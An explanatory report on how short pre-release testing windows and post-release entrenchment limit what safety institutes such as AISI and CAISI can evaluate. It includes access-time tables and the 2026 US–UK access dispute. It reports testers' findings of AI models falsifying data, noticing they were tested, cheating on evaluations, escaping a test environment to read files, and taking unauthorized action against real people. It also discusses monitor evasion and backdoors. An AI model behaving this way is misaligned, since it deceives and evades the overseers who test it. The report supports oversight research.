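# How fast AI deployment limits what safety institutes can evaluate before a model is entrenched

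## What is pre-deployment evaluation, and why does the release date matter?

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases it. Developers do most of this testing, but since 2023 some governments have done part of it through safety institutes, public bodies that study what the most advanced models can do and how they might cause harm. The institutes usually have days or weeks with a model before customers get it. Whether that is a problem depends partly on the tests and partly on how hard it becomes to restrict a model once people and businesses rely on it.

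### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a chemistry paper, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. The frontier also moves, and testers have to guess which unreleased models will be on it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute used the computing power that went into training as a rule of thumb, since capability tends to rise with it. The paper acknowledges that this rule could miss other risky systems.

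A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text, code and images, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Before release, staff measure the model's abilities, try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, and build safeguards such as filters that scan its inputs and outputs. They write up the results, often in a public system card released with the model. These stages overlap. Engineers test unfinished versions and may go back to training after a bad result, so an outsider does not always see the exact version that customers later use.

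An external evaluator is any tester outside the developer, such as a safety institute or a private group. Private groups include METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Release is when a model becomes available outside its developer, either to selected customers or to everyone. These two kinds of release can be weeks apart, so a claim that testers saw a model "before release" is unclear unless it specifies which one. The evaluation window is the time between an external evaluator's first working access to a model and the model's release.

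### What the testers look for

The AI Security Institute lists four priorities. Its staff test whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or misuse chemistry and biology, and whether it can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight. They also test how well the model's safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, and how the model affects users and society, for instance by manipulating what people believe.

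Some evaluation methods take much longer than others. The fastest are question banks, where a second AI model grades the written answers against an expert's marking scheme. For cyber skills, testers often set "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model gets software tools and has to find a "flag" hidden on a target computer. A program can score these, because finding the flag proves success. Expert red teaming is slower, because specialists have to probe the model themselves for dangerous help or weak safeguards. Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search, also take a long time. Nobody can safely test whether a model would enable a large-scale attack, so many of the tasks are stand-ins, and someone has to check that success at them predicts real danger.

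The institute arranges these methods in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a marked rise in a worrying ability, staff spend another one to two weeks testing the model by hand. Alarming results at that stage lead to full red teaming and perhaps uplift studies, which take several more weeks. The three tiers take at least about a month in sequence. The institute presented this scheme as an ideal it was still working towards, and acknowledged that researchers do not know how well quick tests can substitute for slow ones. If the automated tests missed a worrying ability, the slower tests would not begin.

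A clean result therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. The institute wrote that the science was too young for outside tests to confidently assure anyone that a system is safe. When testers find no dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or they may not have tried the right prompt, tool or extra training. The institute has not grown much more confident since. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

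### AISI and CAISI

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The institute tests models before and after release, does research, and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other institutes have adopted. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies.

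AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month.

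The British government has since moved towards compulsion, though accounts differ on how far. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile account, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, which is to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and says detailed rules and consultation will follow. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stated that AISI "is not a regulator" and still listed the lack of a statutory right of access to models and of a power to restrict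 or halt their deployment among ten gaps in British law and policy.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* lists an initial budget of $10 million, formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute. It lists no direct regulatory authority for the US institute.

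In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce announcement, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that he wanted CAISI's evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. FedScoop judged that the name had lost the word "safety" but the main job had stayed more or less the same.

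The name changed again after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that sets out its mandate. Its assessments from earlier in 2026 use the earlier abbreviation, CAISI.

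Developers' cooperation with CAISI is still formally voluntary. NIST tasks CAISI with making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. CAISI also has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That framework is also voluntary, and the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other parts of the US government hold separate powers, for instance over exports.

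CAISI tests American models for danger but also has to promote their use, and these two jobs are in tension. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and a March presentation by NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy at the top of its focus areas.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its effects to know what to change. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the car's worst problem was the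 dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time the car's larger effects were visible, towns had grown up around driving.

Lead in petrol was another of Collingridge's cases. Refiners and engine makers had designed their products around the additive, so removing it meant changing fuel and engines together. Governments eventually did so over several decades. The dilemma is therefore that changing an entrenched technology is slow and expensive, though a determined government can sometimes do it. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available in case they had chosen badly.

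Pre-deployment evaluation is an attempt to get some of the knowledge before release, while the developer can still change or shelve the model without taking anything away from customers. It can only partly succeed, because testers can measure a model's abilities but cannot watch millions of people use it in ways nobody planned. The AI Security Institute points out that a system's risk also depends on circumstances outside it, and that new tools, further training or a better technique discovered by someone else can raise a model's abilities long after release. It therefore suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Testers can keep learning about a model after release, but acting on what they learn may be much harder by then.

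### Four kinds of entrenchment

Entrenchment is the process by which a product becomes harder to restrict or withdraw after its release. Often the cause is a constituency, meaning a group that gains from the product's availability and can put political pressure on those who would restrict it. But a product can also become entrenched without any lobbying, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of entrenchment.

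A model is technically entrenched when no one can recall its copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download the numbers that make it work and run it on their own machines. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, but people would still have their downloaded copies whatever the assessment found. The problem grows as open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which customers reach only through servers the developer controls. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The developer of a closed model can switch it off, so technical entrenchment hardly arises, and any difficulty in withdrawing the model has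 to come from other causes.

A model may become economically entrenched when people rely on it for their work. Smith writes that in October 2026 someone using OpenAI's tools discovered a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs on 70% of websites. A security team that has come to rely on such tools loses protection if a government takes them away. Smith argues that Britain, which has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, depends on American and Chinese models for this kind of work.

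Political entrenchment begins when people who benefit from a product organise, or when a company organises them. In 2015 the ride-hailing company Uber used its app to urge New York riders to email the mayor opposing a proposed cap on its growth. Legal entrenchment happens when officials write rules around a product already in use. California's transport regulator did this in 2013, when it created a new licence category, the "transportation network company", for Uber and its rivals.

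Entrenchment does harm when it keeps in use a product that officials would have restricted if they had known the same facts earlier. It isn't harmful in itself, since users who resist losing a product may be right about its value, and a rule that accommodates a new service may be a good one.

### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about the release date joins the testing problem to the political one:

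1. Evaluation windows are short.
2. Short windows cause external evaluators to miss serious problems.
3. Release quickly creates entrenchment.
4. Problems found after release are therefore less likely to lead to action.

The release date might limit evaluation less than it seems to, for two separate reasons. Evaluators may work alongside a developer for months before anyone sets a launch date. Testers may also be limited by immature science or too little access to the model, in which case a team could miss the same flaw in three months that it missed in one week, and a longer window would not help.

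Entrenchment may also be weaker than the argument needs, or users may be attached to the assistant rather than the model that runs it. Developers often replace their own models, and many users stay with the same assistant when they do. A government that could not withdraw the assistant might still get a flawed model replaced. A problem found late may not require withdrawal anyway, since a developer can tighten safeguards or narrow access while the product stays on sale.

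Finding a problem before release may not lead to action. AISI and CAISI cannot block a release on their own authority, so action has depended largely on the developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. If a company would have released the model anyway, the government would have learned more about the danger from a longer evaluation window, but the release would have been no less likely.

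## How much time do outside evaluators get, and who decides?

Developers sometimes state in a system card how long outside evaluators had with a model, so the claim that evaluation windows are short can be partly checked. Testing usually takes up only part of the window, because evaluators have to write up their results and the developer needs some days to read them. METR, for example, received its first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. It tested for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August.

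### Documented windows, 2023 to 2026

The Substack writer miclchen collected published figures up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it but advises readers to go to the original documents for verified information. Most entries quote those documents, but rows taken from the list are still second-hand. The later rows draw on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), and Kelly.

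| Model and release date | Evaluator | First access to release | Stated length of access or testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began about 7 months before | Not stated | System card, via miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Outside testing groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | Technical report, via miclchen |
| GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | Red teamers | About 10 weeks (inferred) | Not stated | System card, via miclchen |
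| o1-mini (12 September 2024) | METR | 15 days | 12 days | METR, via miclchen |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | METR | 9 days | 6 days | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Not stated | About 1 week | METR, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Not stated | 7 days | System card, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | Not stated | 15 days, or 3 weeks | System card and METR, via miclchen |
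| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | METR | 28 days | 3 weeks | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | System card and Stein et al., via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Less than a week | Stein et al., via miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Not stated | 2 weeks | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | AISI | 11 days or more | 8 days | System card, via miclchen |
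| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not stated | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not stated | 1 week | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not stated, but shorter than 12 days | System card, via miclchen |
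| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | System card, via miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated | 3 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Not stated | "Limited" | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | No access | None before release | Ticong |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September 2026) | AISI | Reportedly no access | Reportedly none before release | Kelly |

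The longest figures are the least precise. GPT-4's seven months run from the day OpenAI began recruiting testers, who may have received the model much later. The ten weeks for GPT-4o come from a red-teaming period that started in early March and continued past the launch into late June. OpenAI did not say how long any one tester had. The two figures for o3 may agree, since fifteen working days make three weeks. The table omits the several weeks Microsoft's red team spent on GPT-5 because Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest investor, is hardly an outsider.

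### The benchmark of 20 business days

miclchen quotes two documents from 2025 on how long an evaluation should take. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods (Appendix 3.4). AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, says only that evaluators often need 20 business days for "substantially novel systems". Twenty business days are four calendar weeks, close to the month or so that AISI's three tiers of testing take in sequence.

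None of the precisely stated testing times in the table reaches the benchmark of 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5, testing for three weeks, or about 15 business days, within a window of exactly 20 weekdays. SecureBio, which tests models on biology and biosecurity, worked on GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which included six weekdays. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the benchmark. The testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro may have met the benchmark, but their testing time is given only as "a number" of weeks.

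Missing the benchmark matters more for some models than for others. When a developer makes a modest update, evaluators can rerun the tests they built for the previous version, and a week may be enough. They need more time when the old tests are no longer informative. Apollo Research received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in the twelve days before its release, and concluded that the further experiments it wanted would take "a significant amount of time" to develop. It declined to give a formal assessment.

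The benchmark also fits badly with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within 129 days, or about 18 weeks. One team testing each model for four weeks would have spent 12 of those weeks on Anthropic's models before testing any from OpenAI or Google. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator that began a 20-business-day test of Astra on its release day would still have been testing it when the other two came out. An institute could test several models in parallel if it had enough staff and computing power.

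### What the table cannot show

For many evaluations, developers never disclose how long the evaluators had access. The list by miclchen includes only models with a stated or approximate access time, so it omits two of the best-known government tests, the joint British and American pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the reports on those tests to November and December 2024. It is hard to guess which way these gaps bias the list, because a developer may prefer not to publish an embarrassingly short access time, while an evaluator who felt rushed has a reason to mention it.

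Several important models of 2026 are missing too. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Ticong doesn't say how long the test lasted. OpenAI worked with the Trump administration on GPT-5.6 well before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), but this doesn't show that testers had working access to the model. The Substack list predates Gemini 4, and its only Google row is for a model from February 2024.

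The number of days is also a poor measure of what an evaluator could do. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, but it tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. Apollo had a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, but it could both run tests at high volume and read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) on only two of them. Apollo had not been able to read the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared some of Astra's results with those of the older GPT-5.5.

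The volume of testing matters because some bad behaviour is rare. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 baseline runs of one simulated task. At that rate, a tester limited to 300 runs would have a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reported that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer caps requests through that connection, so testers quickly hit the limit and cannot run large tests before the launch.

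Money is another constraint that a later launch date would not remove. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Some evaluators, however, get access to a model long before its final testing window. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at multiple stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. AISI's seven days with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot that month may therefore have followed earlier work on related systems, though the table would count only the seven days.

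### Are the windows getting shorter?

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table only partly supports this. METR's testing time on OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview in September 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5 in August 2025, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time on Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, then three working days, then none for Mythos 5.1. AISI got no time with Mythos 5.1 more because of a dispute over access than because of a hurried launch.

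The evidence that testing windows are short is much stronger than the evidence that they are shrinking. These few observations cover different models and different tests. The two shortest stated times, AISI's on Claude Opus 4.6 and Apollo's on GPT-6 Astra, both date from 2026, which fits what testers told Axios. But the long windows of 2023 and 2024 are rough estimates for whole red-teaming programmes, so comparing them with one team's days of testing would exaggerate the decline.

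### Why evaluators cannot insist on more time

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows and restricted access to evaluators' dependence on developers. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," he told Axios, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A private group that asks for three more weeks can bargain only with its own participation, and a developer can release the model without it.

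Government institutes have more standing, but they too rely on developers' consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as updated memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's leaders have not asked for the power to set terms. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

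The developer also picks the launch date and has commercial reasons to choose an early one. A finished model earns nothing until customers can use it, and a rival may release a better one in the meantime. Outside testing has to fit into the time that remains before launch. In the system card that miclchen quotes, Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

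An evaluator can refuse to vouch for a model, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, or attach caveats to its findings, but neither has to delay the model's release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes Apollo's view that, given the limited window and signs that the model knew it was being tested, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. It also includes AISI's admission that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis and kept it from finishing a set of evaluations of whether Astra could evade monitoring during longer tasks with software tools. OpenAI released the model the day it published the card, while AISI was still running follow-up experiments on another worrying result.

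Chan's point about staying on a company's good side also raises the worry that evaluators might soften their criticism to keep their access, which would be hard to detect from outside. Axios reported no case of a developer cutting off a critic, and OpenAI printed the caveats about Astra, which is some evidence against the worry. Developers also benefit from outside testing. According to Ticong, Anthropic changed its defences in response to what government testers found. But developers have less reason to support a longer test when it would probably make them miss a launch date.

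Since at least June 2026, the US government has also had a say. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios reported. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the administration was choosing which organisations could use frontier models early, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed. The government can therefore slow a release without giving any particular evaluator more time, and it can also remove an evaluator altogether, as AISI found in September.

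### How AISI lost early access in September 2026

By 10 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. People familiar with the matter said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Neither side said whether AISI would get the model later.

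Mythos 5.1 was a serious omission from AISI's testing. Anthropic offered it only to selected US organisations because it can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that others could misuse. But it shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available with more of that work blocked. AISI had been allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though that model too was restricted to selected US organisations after a government review. Ticong asked why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently, and Anthropic has not publicly explained. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing. It reported that an external partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident the company rated as low severity.

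A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before AISI did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because whoever first has a model that can find software flaws gets a chance to repair them. But it does not explain why a close ally's testers, working under confidentiality, would add much to the danger.

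The same official said the request applied "because they're American companies" and had been policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Mythos 5, and OpenAI published AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the companies had not followed it consistently. By 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both companies were reportedly holding models back.

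Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the government's request. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order prompted the decision. Stan, citing Politico, says Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but said in its announcement of the model that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

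AISI could not have run its full range of tests for most of that month in any case. It had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its own tests took unauthorized action against real people (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### What the October reversal restored

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. According to Butcher, the newspaper said AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the change as the administration permitting American developers to give Britain early access again. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic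 did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The British government confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep that access and that he was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). British ministers have confirmed the reversal, but the Telegraph's reporting is the main source for the details of what Washington agreed to.

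Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from Politico's report of the request to the Telegraph's report of its reversal. The gap was longer for models from Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 10 September, a month before the reversal. By the time of the reversal, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models were already out, so AISI could test them only after customers had begun to use them.

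AISI regained the voluntary arrangement it had before September. Neither Stan nor Butcher mentions a minimum number of days, a duty on companies to share their models, or a promise that the White House will not repeat its request. The restored terms, as they describe them, would allow a developer to give AISI three working days with its next model. When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

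## What does a short evaluation miss?

AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. In that time, a prepared team can run its existing tests and look over the results, but it will struggle to tell whether a low score reflects the model's real limits, a faulty test or a badly chosen prompt. How much that matters depends on which steps the team had to skip and whether more days would have let it do them.

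### The steps of an evaluation

The evaluator first has to get the model working in its own software. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide, the final version of the model, and a connection that exposed the model's chain of thought (METR, 2026). METR also received what it called a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. A team that has tested the developer's earlier models can reuse much of its set-up, but a new team may need days for this step.

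Standard automated tests come next and give a quick first score, which may be well below what the model can do. Evaluators then try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, staff spent two weeks on elicitation experiments with one leading model. Its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model had not changed. A team with only one week might have reported a score close to the lower one as the model's limit.

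Debugging an evaluation means working out which failures and successes are real. A model may fail because a tool in the test environment crashed, or pass because it found the answer key. METR ran into the second problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

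Models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators repeat their runs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally ran each task ten times per model for the *Trends Report*. Expert red teaming takes too much labour to repeat that often, and AISI says its red teamers usually test each scenario only once.

Human uplift studies are slower still, because researchers have to recruit participants, but they can show whether a model actually helps people do a task, for which automated tests give only indirect evidence. In one AISI study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with a group that had only the internet.

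Evaluators then check their results and write them up, which adds days to even the fastest tests. METR also needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it says the review did not change its conclusions.

The table gives rough estimates of what a team that already has working tests can do in each length of evaluation window. The estimates extrapolate from AISI's published durations to steps for which it gave none.

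| Step | Three days | One week | Four weeks | Several months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up access | If the team has tested similar models | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Standard tests | One pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation | A few changes of prompt | Basic scaffolds | Focused work in one or two areas | New tools and further training |
| Debugging | Obvious faults | Some faults | Most faults | Yes |
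| Repeat runs | Fast tests only | Some | Most automated tests | Yes |
| Human studies | No | No | A small one, if prepared in advance | Yes |
| Writing up | Notes to the developer | A short summary | A full report | A full report |

### Access has three dimensions

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can give evaluators or withhold: time, access to the model, and information, for instance about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. With "black-box" access to the model, evaluators can only send inputs and read the outputs. "Grey-box" access lets them see some of the model's internal workings or train it on their own data, and "white-box" access opens its internals fully. The paper combines the three dimensions into access levels.

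| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, including how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes, when release depends on the results |

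The lowest level in Charnock and colleagues' framework, AL1, calls for 20 business days, a figure taken from the EU's Code of Practice. Even METR's test of GPT-5 was shorter than that. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and often catch only obvious vulnerabilities.

Better access can partly make up for a short evaluation. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities needs fewer runs to get a precise estimate. But the paper does not treat access, information and time as interchangeable. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be very hard to find through black-box access even if the evaluator has read all the training data. More information also helps little if the team has no time to read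 it.

### The odds of finding a flaw

A false negative is a test result that misses a danger the model has. In a false positive, testers overestimate the danger, as METR might have done by counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success. More time can reduce both errors, but false negatives matter more for the release date because a developer may release a dangerous model because of one.

A simple model shows how the risk of a false negative falls with time. Suppose a serious flaw takes 20 days of testing to find on average, and the testers are equally likely to find it on any day if they have not found it already. The chance that they still haven't found it after t days is e^(-t/20), so the chance that they have is

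1 - e^(-t/20).

This gives a team about a 14% chance of finding the flaw in 3 days, 39% in 10, 63% in 20 and 86% in 40. Even a team that tests for 20 days, the average time needed to find the flaw, has a 37% chance of missing it. The first 20 days add 63 percentage points to the chance of finding it, and the next 20 add only 23.

If a model has five such flaws and the testers find each one independently, they are almost certain to find at least one within 20 days but have only about a 10% chance of finding all five. A list of problems that the developer fixed before launch is therefore weak evidence that there were no others.

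The 20-day average is an illustration, and the assumption of a constant rate fails in several ways. Testers find nothing during setup, so if setup takes three days, a three-day test has no chance of finding a serious flaw and a ten-day test has about a 30% chance instead of 39%. The rate can also fall over time because testers find the easy flaws first. If half of all serious flaws take 5 days to find on average and the other half take 35, the overall average is still 20 days, but a three-day test now finds 27% of them and a 40-day test finds 84%, slightly fewer than before.

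Some flaws may be impossible to find with the methods or access the team has. If half of them are, even a long window can't raise the chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw above 50%. The chance also depends on staffing. Two teams working independently at the same rate are as likely to find a flaw in 10 days as one team is in 20, provided the developer lets both run enough tests.

### What evaluators have reported

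METR has acknowledged limits in several of its evaluations. After testing o1-preview for six days in 2024, it found that the model did not exceed the best public models on METR's tasks, but it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. METR (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but it based this mainly on its general understanding of frontier models and did not think its own tests were enough to rule such risks out.

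TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it had tested o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time", with simple scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to raise the scores. METR had about three weeks, one of the longer periods on record. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time, but METR named specific work it had not done.

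In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a much larger cut in testing time. According to TechBriefly's summary, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months. They had been given six months for GPT-4, and some of its concerning capabilities were discovered only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

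The account of GPT-4 is the clearest evidence that some dangers take months to find. A tester who stopped after 20 business days would have missed them. But the sources were anonymous, and their figures don't describe every evaluator, since METR had about three weeks with o3. It is also unclear how much of the two months involved active testing. Evaluators in 2023 had fewer ready-made tests, so a team today might find the same problems sooner.

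Andrew White, a member of GPT-4's red team, told the Financial Times (2023) that he had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. With those tools it could suggest a compound that might act as a chemical weapon and find somewhere to have it made. OpenAI used the findings to block such answers before the wider release. Testing the model's chemistry knowledge alone might not have revealed the danger, which came from combining the model with tools.

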